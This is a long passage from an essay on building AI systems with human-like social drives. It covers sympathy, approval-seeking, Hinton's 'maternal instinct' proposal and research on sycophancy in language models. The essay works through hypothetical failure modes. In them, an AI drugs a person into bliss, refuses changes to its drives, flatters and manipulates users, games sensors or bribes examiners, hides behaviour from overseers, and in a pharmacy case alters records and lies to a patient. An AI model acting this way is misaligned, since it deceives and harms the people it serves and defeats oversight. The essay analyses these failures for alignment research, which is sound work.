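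A human friend who cared only about Mara's pleasure would still find her a teacher. He might have a 1% chance of keeping her on the drip, and if he failed she might be frightened and angry, at −5 a day, for all 100 days. His expected reward from trying would be 0.01 × 985 − 0.99 × 500, or about −485. The drip becomes the better plan once the chance of success exceeds about 54%. A superintelligent machine could presumably exceed that threshold, so a machine with this drive would switch from finding her a teacher to drugging her as it became more capable.

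Mara's objections matter to the machine only as long as they make her unhappy, and on the drip she stops objecting. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes calls this outcome "bliss-maxxing". He adds that the machine might go further, killing everyone and filling the universe with hedonium, a hypothetical material that feels as much pleasure as possible for its size. He doesn't think this is the worst possible future, but he wants people to be able to keep living normal lives if they want to, and thinks the vast majority would agree.

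People feel a weaker version of the same pull. As examples, Byrnes cites the history of lobotomies and the temptation to step in when people are struggling, even if they find meaning in the struggle. Yet few of us would slip a magical antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against his wishes. Byrnes credits this restraint mostly to a separate drive, Approval Reward, and the pride that grows out of it. A machine with only Sympathy Reward would lack this source of restraint.

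Turner's argument about reward suggests that a machine might come to value music lessons and friendships for their own sake if it spent its early life finding people violin teachers. It might then refuse to replace them with a drip that supplies pleasure. Byrnes would expect the machine to gradually lose these values as it kept learning, until only the pleasure mattered to it.

Making the sympathy weaker works only if the machine has other drives. Byrnes argues that extremely strong sympathy would override every other motive and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so a useful setting should exist somewhere in between, though he doesn't know where. If sympathy is the machine's only drive, cutting every reward to a tenth turns 985 and 300 into 98.5 and 30, and the drip still earns the larger reward.

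### Who counts as someone

So far we have assumed that the machine at least cares about the right people. Philosophers call the set of beings whose feelings an agent cares about its moral circle, and a designer could make this circle too narrow or too wide. The machine might be as indifferent to people as most of us are to bacteria, or it might spend resources that people need on the welfare of teddy bears.

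Byrnes lists several ways a person can fail to feel sympathy, which correspond to parts of the previous section's formula, r = a × f × p. An observer may never think about the sufferer at all. He may think of her as an automaton, or notice only her deformity, so that his person flag stays off. He may see her as an enemy, which makes *f* negative, or as unimportant, which makes *a* small. Or he may believe that she is doing fine, which gets *p* wrong. Forbidding negative values of *f* would prevent spite, but he could still be indifferent for any of the other reasons.

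Sympathy itself often gives us a motive to make these errors. Suppose a machine answers letters from a landlord's unhappy tenants and finds each letter unpleasant to read. Repairing the tenant's boiler would end the unpleasantness, but so would leaving the letters unopened, deciding that the tenants exaggerate, or coming to think of them as case numbers. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they look away. His explanations include love, anxiety that keeps pulling our attention back, an innate drive to think about other people, and the pleasure of imagining how compassionate we look. A machine with only Sympathy Reward would have none of these motives.

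I doubt that a good planner would always ignore the letters. The machine would still know the flats were cold after it stopped reading, so if it had come to want the tenants to be happy, a plan to stop reading should look bad to it. But people who sincerely want others to be happy still change the channel when a famine appears on the news. They decide what to think about next in a moment, without comparing long-term plans, and a brain-like machine might do the same.

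Blame gives people another reason to stay away from suffering. The writer Jai observed that we tend to condemn people who get involved in a problem without solving it, even if they improve it slightly, while we ignore those who do nothing. Byrnes's explanation is that we learn to pick out sympathetic people by watching how they behave when they meet someone in trouble, so a person who never meets the sufferer gives us no evidence either way.

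Byrnes illustrates the opposite error with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's language model LaMDA because he believed it had feelings. People disagree about what can feel, and therefore about which cases are errors. Some people think insects are not sentient. If they are right, campaigners for insect welfare are wasting their money, but otherwise most other people are ignoring an enormous amount of suffering. Where people draw the line also depends on more than evidence. Byrnes notes that someone may start to care about bees because his friends do.

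A designer would have more control than a parent. Ordinary machine learning can already detect human faces and voices, and Byrnes would tune the detectors to people and leave out animals. The machine would then treat animals well to the extent that people wanted it to, and he says people mostly want that "when it's costless". That condition excludes a lot, since it costs more to keep a hen well than badly. The detectors can also miss people, so the machine may feel nothing for a patient it knows only from a database record.

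### Two agents and one supply of food

No one has tested Sympathy Reward in a brain-like machine, but researchers have given much simpler agents social drives. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes a simulation based on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has all the food, and at each step it can either eat or pass food to a partner that cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and it then stays low until the agent gets food.

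The reward is homeostatic, like the robot's reward for charging its battery. The agent's distance from its preferred state, called its drive, is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. In some runs, the researchers added half the partner's drive to the agent's own:

D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

Suppose the agent has high energy and its partner has low energy. If the agent passes the food, it has a 10% chance of running low itself, for an average loss of about 0.29. Without the coupling, it gains nothing by passing the food, so it eats it. With the coupling, its partner's recovery reduces the agent's own drive by 1.47, so it passes the food.

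The researchers also tried letting the agent see its partner's energy without being affected by it, but the agent still hardly ever shared. An agent that was affected by its partner's energy but couldn't see it passed food constantly, whether or not the partner was hungry. An agent that could see its partner's energy and was affected by it passed food mostly when the partner needed it.

In a harder version, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. It also had to infer the partner's energy from five numbers that stood in for a facial expression, which it learned to do from how its own expression changed with its energy. The researchers ran each condition 20 times and measured how many steps passed before either agent ran out of energy or overate. When the agent could see the partner's need but didn't share it, the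 pair lasted 342 to 356 steps on average. A partner that started at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the agent was probably doing almost nothing for it. When the agent did share the need, the pair lasted 2,147 to 2,812 steps.

The agents in these results resemble the sociopath who understands people perfectly without caring about them. But Yoshida and Man's food-sharing game partly guaranteed this result, because sharing could never benefit a selfish agent. A third experiment was a fairer test. Both agents could move around a field, and at every step each had a small chance of an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. The two ran the same neural network, so an agent that learned to help would also have a helpful partner. Agents without the coupling still didn't learn to help. They may just have been short-sighted, because their discount factor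 of 0.99 made a reward 500 steps away count for less than 1% as much as an immediate one.

In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (April 2026), Sanyal repeated the comparison with a hand-built agent whose every calculation he could inspect. The agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. It switches from eating to sharing once the weight on its partner's distress exceeds about 0.91. Sharing leaves the agent with 0.54 instead of 0.79, and its partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. When Sanyal cut the coupling or gave the agent a false reading of its partner's energy, it stopped helping.

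He then made the agents carry food along a corridor. When living and moving used little energy, a weight of 0.25 was enough to make the agent help, but when they used more, no weight he tried, up to 1, got the partner rescued in time. So caring more doesn't always help, at least when the agent isn't capable enough to act on it. Sanyal, who works independently, avoids calling any of this empathy. His agents never learn, and his tasks have no randomness, so repeating them 64 times gave identical results.

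### Envy and guilt

Yoshida and Man's agents respond to need, but people also care about fairness. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula by the economists Fehr and Schmidt for groups of five learning agents:

U = r − (α/4) × (total by which others are ahead of me) − (β/4) × (total by which I am ahead of others)

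Here r is the agent's own reward. The researchers compare the α term to envy and the β term to guilt, and they got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

In a game called Cleanup, agents collect apples that grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Selfish agents preferred to let others clean, and they failed to cooperate. In groups where all five agents felt guilt, two of them cleaned consistently and the group got many more apples. Guilt helped because it arrived straight away, while the harm from neglecting the water supply came much later. When the researchers delayed the guilt, its benefit disappeared. This supports the idea that social drives make up for poor planning. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so guilt worked only when nearly everyone had it.

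Envy worked better in Harvest, a game where apples stop growing back if agents pick too many in one place. Agents could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points, and a single envious agent could keep the rest from overpicking. Suppose four agents have 10 points each and the fifth has 18. If one of the four has only the envy term, its U is 10 − (5/4) × 8 = 0. If it fines the leader, it drops to 9 points and falls slightly behind the other three, but its U rises to 9 − (5/4) × 3 = 5.25. The fine leaves the group 51 points poorer. In the experiments, too, fines wasted a huge amount of the group's reward.

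An envious machine would have a reason to make people worse off even when it gained nothing. In another of the experiments, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer neighbour's apples, with no benefit to themselves. So a designer who wants a caring machine should be wary of copying the whole human sense of fairness. These agents also had to see everybody's rewards, which a real machine couldn't. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) explores how agents could cooperate without that information.

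### Shared pain and a broken vat

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has tried to copy more of the brain's machinery. In *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022) gave an agent on a grid a simple form of pain. The agent predicts where each move will take it. If it hits a dangerous object, its movements go wrong, so it goes left when it tries to go right. The failed prediction puts it in a state of pain and turns it red. Because it sees the colour shortly after the pain begins, its artificial neurons come to associate pain with red over 100 rounds of training.

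The researchers then put this agent in a safe area, where it could see a second agent blunder into danger. When the second agent turned red, the first felt pain. The first agent discovered by accident that touching a switch let the other escape, which ended the pain for both of them. This relief acted as a reward, so the agent learned the shortest route to the switch. Some of its neurons fired for its own actions but not for those it saw, so it could tell its own pain from its companion's and didn't turn red itself.

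This is close to a working toy version of Byrnes's echo, and it has the same weakness as human sympathy. The agent's drive is to make the redness go away, so green paint would satisfy it as well as a rescue would.

A later model from the same group estimates how good a person's situation is, rather than measuring pain. Its task comes from a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) give an agent 1 point for reaching a goal and subtract 0.01 for each step. The agent can smash vats, and if it walks into one it stays stuck until the end of the round. It learns how good each situation would be under a set of random rewards, and so learns from its own mishaps what being stuck is like. The agent then judges a trapped person's situation as if it were its own.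 A separate penalty discourages it from breaking things.

The table gives the share of trapped people whom the agent rescued, averaged over the last 100 rounds of training:

| Position of the trapped person | Goal only | Goal and breakage penalty | Goal and empathy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's way | 0.987 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Off to one side | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
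| In a C-shaped layout | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Rescue needs a detour | 0.035 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

The agent with no interest in people rescued nearly everyone in the top row because the vat happened to block its shortest route. An observer who saw only that test would have called it kind. Moving the vat a little revealed the difference. A test of a more capable machine would also have to include situations where being kind interferes with the machine's other goals.

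The empathy term in this model assigns value to what a person could go on to do, not to how pleased she is. Mara strapped to a drip would therefore score about as low as someone stuck in a vat. The term might discourage forced happiness, but like a drive to empower people, it wouldn't stop a machine from changing what Mara wants.

### Hinton's mothers

Hinton's proposal starts from a claim he made at a conference in Las Vegas that a smart AI would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. Hinton doesn't expect people to control such a machine by force, so he looked for cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and the only one he could find was a baby and its mother.

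He also gave a reason to think the arrangement would last. A superintelligent machine could presumably rewrite itself, but he said most of the AI mothers "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", because they wouldn't want us to die. The pastry chef turned down the chalk pill for the same kind of reason. A mother offered a pill that would end her love for her child would refuse it too, because she would picture the child neglected.

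I think this part of the argument is sound, but it applies equally to an instinct that has gone wrong. A machine that wants Mara on a drip would also refuse to let anyone change its mind, because it would believe the change would make her suffer. The engineers would have to get the instinct right before the machine became powerful enough to stop them from changing it. The word "most" is also less comforting than it sounds if a single superintelligence without the instinct could do great damage.

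Hinton has kept to the idea since. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, first published in a different version in August 2025, Rogelberg (2026) quotes him as saying that "they will be the mothers, and we will be the babies". In *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, Boran (2026) says he repeated the proposal on Canadian radio in February 2026. She also quotes him as saying he prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but not your mother. Hinton means this as an advantage, but many people would want to be able to fire a machine that ran their lives.

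Boran finds the metaphor sexist, because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women, and she argues that we need governance and accountability instead. She also notes that critics consider the maternal instinct partly a myth, since people's experiences of birth and caregiving vary so much. A designer could avoid some of this criticism by talking about parents instead of mothers. The variation is a harder problem, because if mothers don't share one reliable instinct, engineers may not have one to copy.

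The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that a mother's care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. In Boran's summary of his view, a machine could at best simulate caring, and it might stop if its incentives changed. The vole experiments, in which extra hormone receptors strengthened bonding, give some support to the claim that care depends on chemistry. But a hormone may matter mainly as a signal, for example by making a mother's brain respond more strongly to crying, and software can carry signals too. The agents of Feng and colleagues help each other without any chemistry. They may or may not feel anything, but a machine might protect us reliably even if it has no feelings.

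Thagard's worry about incentives seems more serious to me, at least for a machine that has only learned to talk like a mother. Its caring words are a means to something else, and it may drop them when they stop being useful. A brain-like machine whose reward depended on our welfare would be different, because caring for us would be its goal.

### What the instinct would look like in code

Yann LeCun replied to Hinton that designers should hard-wire empathy and submission to humans. Like Hinton's maternal instinct, these terms describe the behaviour we want, and an engineer would still have to turn them into a program.

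Byrnes has gone furthest in asking what that program would contain. The reward function first needs access to the machine's concepts of human feelings. The machine could have feelings like ours and learn to recognise them in us, much as Yoshida and Man's agents read each other's expressions. But those agents had identical bodies and expressions, and a machine whose body is nothing like ours could easily misread us. Alternatively, the machine could watch many videos of people, and programmers could then search inside it for the patterns that stand for joy or pain. Byrnes tentatively prefers this second approach. He doubts that anyone could write the concepts by hand, because the hard part is specifying how joy relates to everything else in the world.

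The program must also make the machine think about people's feelings when it notices people, and then turn those thoughts into reward. Byrnes sees no plausible way to do this except by copying the brain's method. He would have the machine watch videos of people. This could give it sympathy but not a wish for approval, because the people in the videos aren't thinking about the machine.

Code for a maternal instinct would also have to specify whom the machine should favour, because a mother cares far more about her own child than about other people's. If the machine cared for one family, it might take medicine from the neighbours to give to that family. If it cared for everyone equally, it would have to weigh one person's happiness against another's, which is a large part of moral philosophy and not much like an instinct.

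Submission looks easier to program, because a designer could have the machine check every plan against people's orders and drop any plan that breaks one. This would help Mara, who could tell it to leave her alone. But an order is also a learned concept, so the symbol grounding problem applies here too. People also give conflicting orders and cruel ones. Combining submission with empathy adds another problem, because a machine that wants Mara to be blissful and needs her permission has a strong reason to talk her into giving it.

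### Whether a mother lets her child choose

A baby has only limited control over its mother. She gets out of bed when it cries, but she doesn't let it decide whether to get vaccinated or play with the scissors. She is usually right to respond to its needs but overrule its choices.

Good parents also hand over more decisions as the child grows up, partly because the child comes to understand the world as well as they do. A superintelligent machine would not have that reason, since the gap between its understanding and ours might only widen. It could see a fifty-year-old surgeon who wanted to take up motorcycling much as we see a toddler near a staircase. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher and an old friend of Hinton's, objected to his framing and called for AI that preserves "human dignity" and "human agency". Parental love can include respect for a grown child's choices, but a designer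 would have to build that respect in, because a machine could want someone to be safe and happy without respecting their choices.

### The pharmacy case with sympathy

Suppose the brain that found last week's harmless dosing error in the hospital pharmacy has only Sympathy Reward.

Unlike the brain with a button, this one cares about the patient, so it may prefer to keep quiet. Suppose hearing about the error would frighten her (−2) and embarrass the manager (−1). A report might also lead to a review that spares a later patient the same mistake. If the review has a 5% chance of preventing a harm of −40, its expected benefit is 2, which is less than the total harm of 3, so the brain hides the error. If the harm would be −100, the expected benefit is 5 and the brain reports the error.

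The brain hasn't seen or heard the later patient yet, so it may also care less about her than about the two people it talks to every day. But even if it cares about all three equally, it would prefer another plan to either of these. It can quietly correct the procedure that caused the error, alter the record, and tell the patient, if she asks, that her treatment went perfectly.

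## A brain that works to win human approval

The sympathetic brain wants people to feel good, regardless of what they think of the brain. A designer could instead reward a brain when people are pleased with it. People have a version of this drive, which Byrnes calls Approval Reward, but in people it also produces pride, which can keep someone honest when no one is watching. A simpler brain might have no pride. It would want approval as an outcome, as another machine might want paperclips, and would use any means that worked to get it.

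Wanting approval differs a little from wanting a button pressed, because a robot can press a button but only a person can approve. To reward real approval, engineers would have to find the learned pattern in the brain that stands for "she is pleased with me", which is at least as hard as finding the one for "she is happy". They would probably reward a smile, a kind word or a rating instead, and the brain might then learn to want those.

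The designer also has to decide when approval counts. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that wanting immediate approval leads to sycophancy and wanting eventual approval leads to brainwashing.

### Approval now

Suppose the pastry chef, now forty and the owner of a busy shop, wants to open a second one. She shows her plan to an artificial brain that wants her to be pleased with it when the conversation ends. The brain sees that the rent will ruin her within two years. In made-up numbers, warning her will earn 3 points of approval, because she respects honesty but was hoping for good news. Calling the plan brilliant will earn 8, so the brain does that.

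This is sycophancy, or saying what pleases people instead of what is true or useful to them. The brain gains nothing from what happens to the chef's shop after she leaves the room. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says that a sycophantic AI may also exploit the quirks of the people who judge its answers to make the answers look better without improving them.

An independent check could reverse the result. Say there is a probability q that her accountant will go through the figures before she reacts. If he finds that the brain misled her, her approval drops to −10. If he confirms its warning, her approval rises from 3 to 6. The expected approval for each answer is then:

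Flattery: 8(1 − q) − 10q = 8 − 18q

Truth: 3(1 − q) + 6q = 3 + 3q

Telling the truth wins more approval on average once q is above 5/21, or about 24%. The accountant therefore doesn't have to check every plan, provided the brain can't tell which ones he will check. But he has to finish checking before the chef reacts. If he finds the problem a month later, she will be furious, but that won't deter a brain that wants only today's approval.

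He also has to be hard to fool. If he confirms every true warning but catches only half of the false answers, he must check about 42% of the plans for honesty to win more approval than flattery. If he catches fewer than one in nine of the false answers, flattery wins more approval even when he checks every plan. A more capable brain will write more convincing false answers, so a check that works this year may fail later even if the brain's drive hasn't changed.

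For some questions, nobody can reliably check the answer. Byrnes imagines asking a brain that seeks human approval how to make a superintelligent machine safe. It would try to convince the people who asked, and he points out that wrong answers to this question clearly convince people, since the experts disagree with one another.

A designer might hope people will mostly reward honest answers, so that the brain comes to value honesty itself. Byrnes doubts this would work, for much the same reason that the kitchen robot learned to wash the knife only when watched. Some of the answers people praise are dishonest, but all of them come across well. He also thinks "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty, because it helps the brain predict how a listener will react in the next few seconds. If he is right, a designer can't rely on stopping the brain's learning early, while it is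 still sincere, because it may never go through a sincere stage. He has no experiment on a brain-like machine showing which it would learn first.

### Approval in the long run

The obvious fix is to reward the brain for the chef's opinion of it over the next ten years. If it flatters her, it gets 8 points in the first year, but then the shop fails and she resents the brain, so it loses 10 points a year for nine years and ends with −82. If it warns her, it gets 3 points in the first year. Then a rival takes the same premises and goes bankrupt, and she is grateful, so the brain gets 6 points a year for nine years and ends with 57. The brain therefore gets more reward by telling her the truth.

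But the brain could also manipulate her over more than one conversation, persuading her that the bank caused the failure and gradually turning her against the accountant and the friends who say otherwise. If this worked, she would adore the brain at 10 a year, for a total of 100. If she found out, she might hate it at −10 a year, for a total of −100. With a probability p of success, manipulation scores 200p − 100 on average, which is more than the 57 from honesty once p exceeds about 79%. As with Mara's drip, the brain treats her well only until it is skilled enough for a worse option to score higher.

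The brain could also change what she wants, since people are easier to please when they have lower standards or no one else to talk to. In Byrnes's dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist expects a superintelligence that wants admiration to turn people into adoring fans and then alter their brains so that they can adore it more. Without defending the desire for admiration, the optimist replies that human approval-seeking also leads to pride in one's virtues, which the simple brain lacks.

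A designer could try to count only approval that the chef gives freely, but this requires defining manipulation, and Byrnes doubts that a precise definition exists. Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents instead choose actions a person would approve of, without trying to bring about her approval.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Nobody can test these predictions on a brain-like machine. Language models provide a partial test because developers train them on people's judgements of their answers, but these models start from human text and don't plan ten years ahead.

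On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had seen a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

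In this kind of training, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

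The effect of approval is hard to isolate in this episode because OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company offered its explanation only as an early assessment. Its testing is more instructive. A small group of users tried the update and liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users were happy. Measuring whether users like a model can't reveal that it has learned to win their approval. The expert testers came closer to providing an independent check, and OpenAI later said overruling them was the wrong decision.

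In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is the chef's ten-year repair. It seems sensible for a chatbot that can't plan far ahead, but it would give a powerful planner a motive to manipulate users.

### Do people reward flattery?

Researchers noticed sycophancy well before 2025. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues found larger models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues then studied sycophancy in five AI assistants and found that people often preferred a well-written sycophantic response.

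In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models on personal advice, where no answer key exists. They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models said on average that the writer was not at fault in 51% of them. The researchers also wrote 6,560 statements describing harmful or irresponsible actions, including deception and self-harm, and the models endorsed 47% of the actions on which they took a clear position. Reddit voters can be wrong and mostly reflect American norms, but a difference in taste is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

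Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Half talked to a version that affirmed what they had done, and half to a version that didn't. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the affirming version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other experiment, participants read a made-up dilemma and a single AI response, and the effects were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points.

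Participants in both experiments rated the flattering responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering AI more, and were more willing to use it again. A 9% difference is small in one conversation, but a model trained on millions of ratings can learn a slight preference if it is consistent. The results also bear on manipulation, because the AI made people more certain of themselves and more inclined to return, even though it planned neither effect. They don't show how long these effects last, because participants reported their intentions soon after the conversation.

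### Where the flattery comes from

If people reward flattery, training on their preferences should make a model more sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. Each started as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then trained it on examples of good responses to instructions, and after that on pairs of responses in which one was marked as better. Two of the models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, also went through a last stage that rewarded answers a program could verify as correct.

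The researchers used three tests. The factual test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The opinion test measures how often it sides with the user's stated views when it has two options. The social test measures how far it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. Higher scores, in per cent, mean more sycophancy:

| Test | Model | Base | After examples | After preferences | Final |
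|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Factual | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Factual | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
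| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanies sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly the training datasets triggered it. For every model, the four datasets that triggered it most strongly were collections of example responses. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove those datasets caused the behaviour.

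These results count against the simple explanation that models flatter us because they have learned to seek our approval. People in conversation agree with each other fairly often, so a model that imitates them will agree with its user fairly often too, and it can do this without wanting anything. The largest rise in either of the last two stages also fits that explanation poorly. OLMo 3's opinion score rose from 81.8 to 93.5 after the stage that rewards verifiable answers, so rewarding a model for correct answers that a program can check may do nothing for its honesty elsewhere.

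Human approval may still have influenced the models earlier than the table suggests. People choose the example responses, presumably because they like them. Developers sometimes take these responses from existing models, as OpenAI does, and those models may already have learned from human ratings. The three models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-4o, and their developers weren't rewarding them for thumbs-up clicks from the public.

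The scores should be read with some caution because they depend partly on how sycophancy is tested. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which measured sycophancy changed substantially depending on whether the user asked a question or made an assertion. Most tests also use a second AI to decide what counts as sycophantic, often without comparing its verdicts with people's. The finding that people prefer flattery doesn't depend on an AI judge, because Cheng's participants gave the ratings themselves. A brain-like machine with no human text to imitate would learn its social behaviour largely from that preference.

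### Silver and Sutton's proposal

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton criticise rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert rates an agent's advice before anyone has tried it. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. For agents that learn mainly from their own experience, Silver and Sutton propose rewards based on the results of following the advice. For example, someone who has eaten the cake would rate an agent's recipe, rather than an expert who has only read it.

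They call rewards of this kind grounded, because they measure the effects of the agent's actions in the world. An agent that teaches Spanish could learn from exam results, and one that improves fitness could learn from heart rate, sleep and steps taken. This helps prevent ordinary flattery, because an agent whose reward depends on the exam gains nothing by telling a bad student that he is fluent.

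A single measurement would be a poor guide to what a person wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that adapts to its user. A neural network would choose and combine the measurements according to the user's goal, and his reported satisfaction would adjust the combination over time. In a simple version, the agent's reward is

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

Each x is a measurement, such as an exam mark or hours of sleep, and each w is its weight. If the agent wakes the student at midnight to practise verbs and he complains, the weight on sleep goes up. The agent pursues the measurements from day to day, but the whole system is designed to satisfy the user. Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a bad reward this way, for instance by showing concern before a paperclip maker had used up the Earth's resources. They admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

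Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that every available setting of the weights is dangerous. If steps on a wearable tracker earn reward, the agent can strap the tracker to a paint shaker. If exam results earn reward, it can bribe or threaten the examiner. He calls the space of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit" and sees little use in clever ways of moving around in it.

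Byrnes thinks that relying on user satisfaction doesn't solve the problem, because an agent could force people to give positive feedback, just as it could force them to press a reward button, or modify them to show more signs of happiness. Silver and Sutton compare their scheme to the way people set goals for each other and change them when someone games the system. Byrnes thinks the comparison fails for a very capable agent, which would foresee the change and plan around it, perhaps by hiding the behaviour that people would complain about.

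His objection is strongest against an agent that can overpower or deceive its users. He accepts that developers can fix weaker agents by trial and error, and admits that the published description is vague and that he may have misread it. But Silver and Sutton do not explain how the satisfaction signal would distinguish a contented user from a frightened or deluded one, and their scheme depends on that distinction.

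A shorter horizon would help, because an agent that cares about the student's satisfaction only for the next hour has little reason to seize power. Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied a related method called MONA, which discourages long-term plans that people don't understand. Byrnes finds it too limiting, because it gives up the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive to build. It also brings back the incentive to flatter.

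### Why someone might build it anyway

A brain that wants human approval at least needs people to exist, unlike one that wants to make paperclips. It would lose everything it cares about if we died out. It doesn't need us to be free or well informed, but even its worst outcomes would fall somewhat short of extinction.

A brain that wants approval is also easy to correct while it is too weak to manipulate people. It dislikes disapproval for its own sake, so if its owner frowns at a plan, it has reason to drop the plan and to ask before trying the next one. If it wants only immediate approval, it would probably let engineers retrain it too, since cooperating pleases them now and it doesn't care about its future goals. Silver and Sutton similarly see a safety benefit in an agent that could notice people's distress and change its behaviour.

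Such a brain could do valuable work wherever people can check the results. If a mathematician runs every proof through a reliable proof checker before she praises it, the brain must find a valid proof to please her. The optimist in Byrnes's dialogue makes this point. He also suggests that debates between such brains might help people judge harder questions, since neither debater would be plotting an escape. The pessimist replies that a brain that wants its listener to feel understood may not try very hard to win an argument against her.

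Byrnes still ranks the design below one that wants to find and tell the truth. He expects somebody else to build an uncontrolled brain-like machine soon after the first one, and he doubts that any task whose results people can easily check would protect the world from it. Someone who expects more time before that happens could reasonably value the design more highly. Byrnes would keep some desire for real people's approval in a mixture of motives, partly because it encourages respect for democratic fairness.

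### Is it wrong to make a mind that craves approval?

If the brain can feel, we might also wrong it by making it want our approval. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended creating artificial beings that want to serve people. Unlike a slave, whose owner forces him to act against his wishes, such a servant would enjoy its work. Its desire to serve would be as much its own as our desires are ours, since we didn't choose our drives either. It also couldn't complain that its makers should have given it other desires, because a being with very different desires might have been someone else.

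Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree. They argue that if we make an AI that deserves as much moral consideration as a person, we should give it self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those we chose for it. They are especially worried about a being designed to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its makers. Its cheerfulness wouldn't reassure them, because we would have given it a mistaken view of its worth by designing it to value its life so far below our convenience.

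The dispute is about whether satisfying a desire is enough when someone else installed the desire for his own benefit. Petersen's argument works best for a robot that loves folding laundry, since there is always more laundry. A craving for approval is riskier to give anyone, because people are often too busy, ungrateful or cruel to satisfy it, and the brain would suffer each time they didn't. Its owner could also exploit the craving by withholding praise until the brain worked harder.

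A brain that works to win human approval would also be an unreliable source about its own welfare. If someone asked whether it minded its life, it would have a strong motive to give the answer they hoped for, so we would learn very little from its saying that it was content. The kind of self-respect that Schwitzgebel and Garza want would let it complain, but only by making it willing to displease people. A designer can't add much of that willingness without giving up the original design.

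### The pharmacy case with approval

Suppose the brain in the hospital pharmacy wants only approval, and finds last week's dosing error, which nobody else will ever discover.

If the brain wants approval now, it expects the manager to be a little disappointed by a report and content with a clean file, so it alters the record. She could change its mind by responding warmly to confessions. But it would then confess whatever it expected her to admire it for confessing, in the words most likely to move her, whether or not the confession was true.

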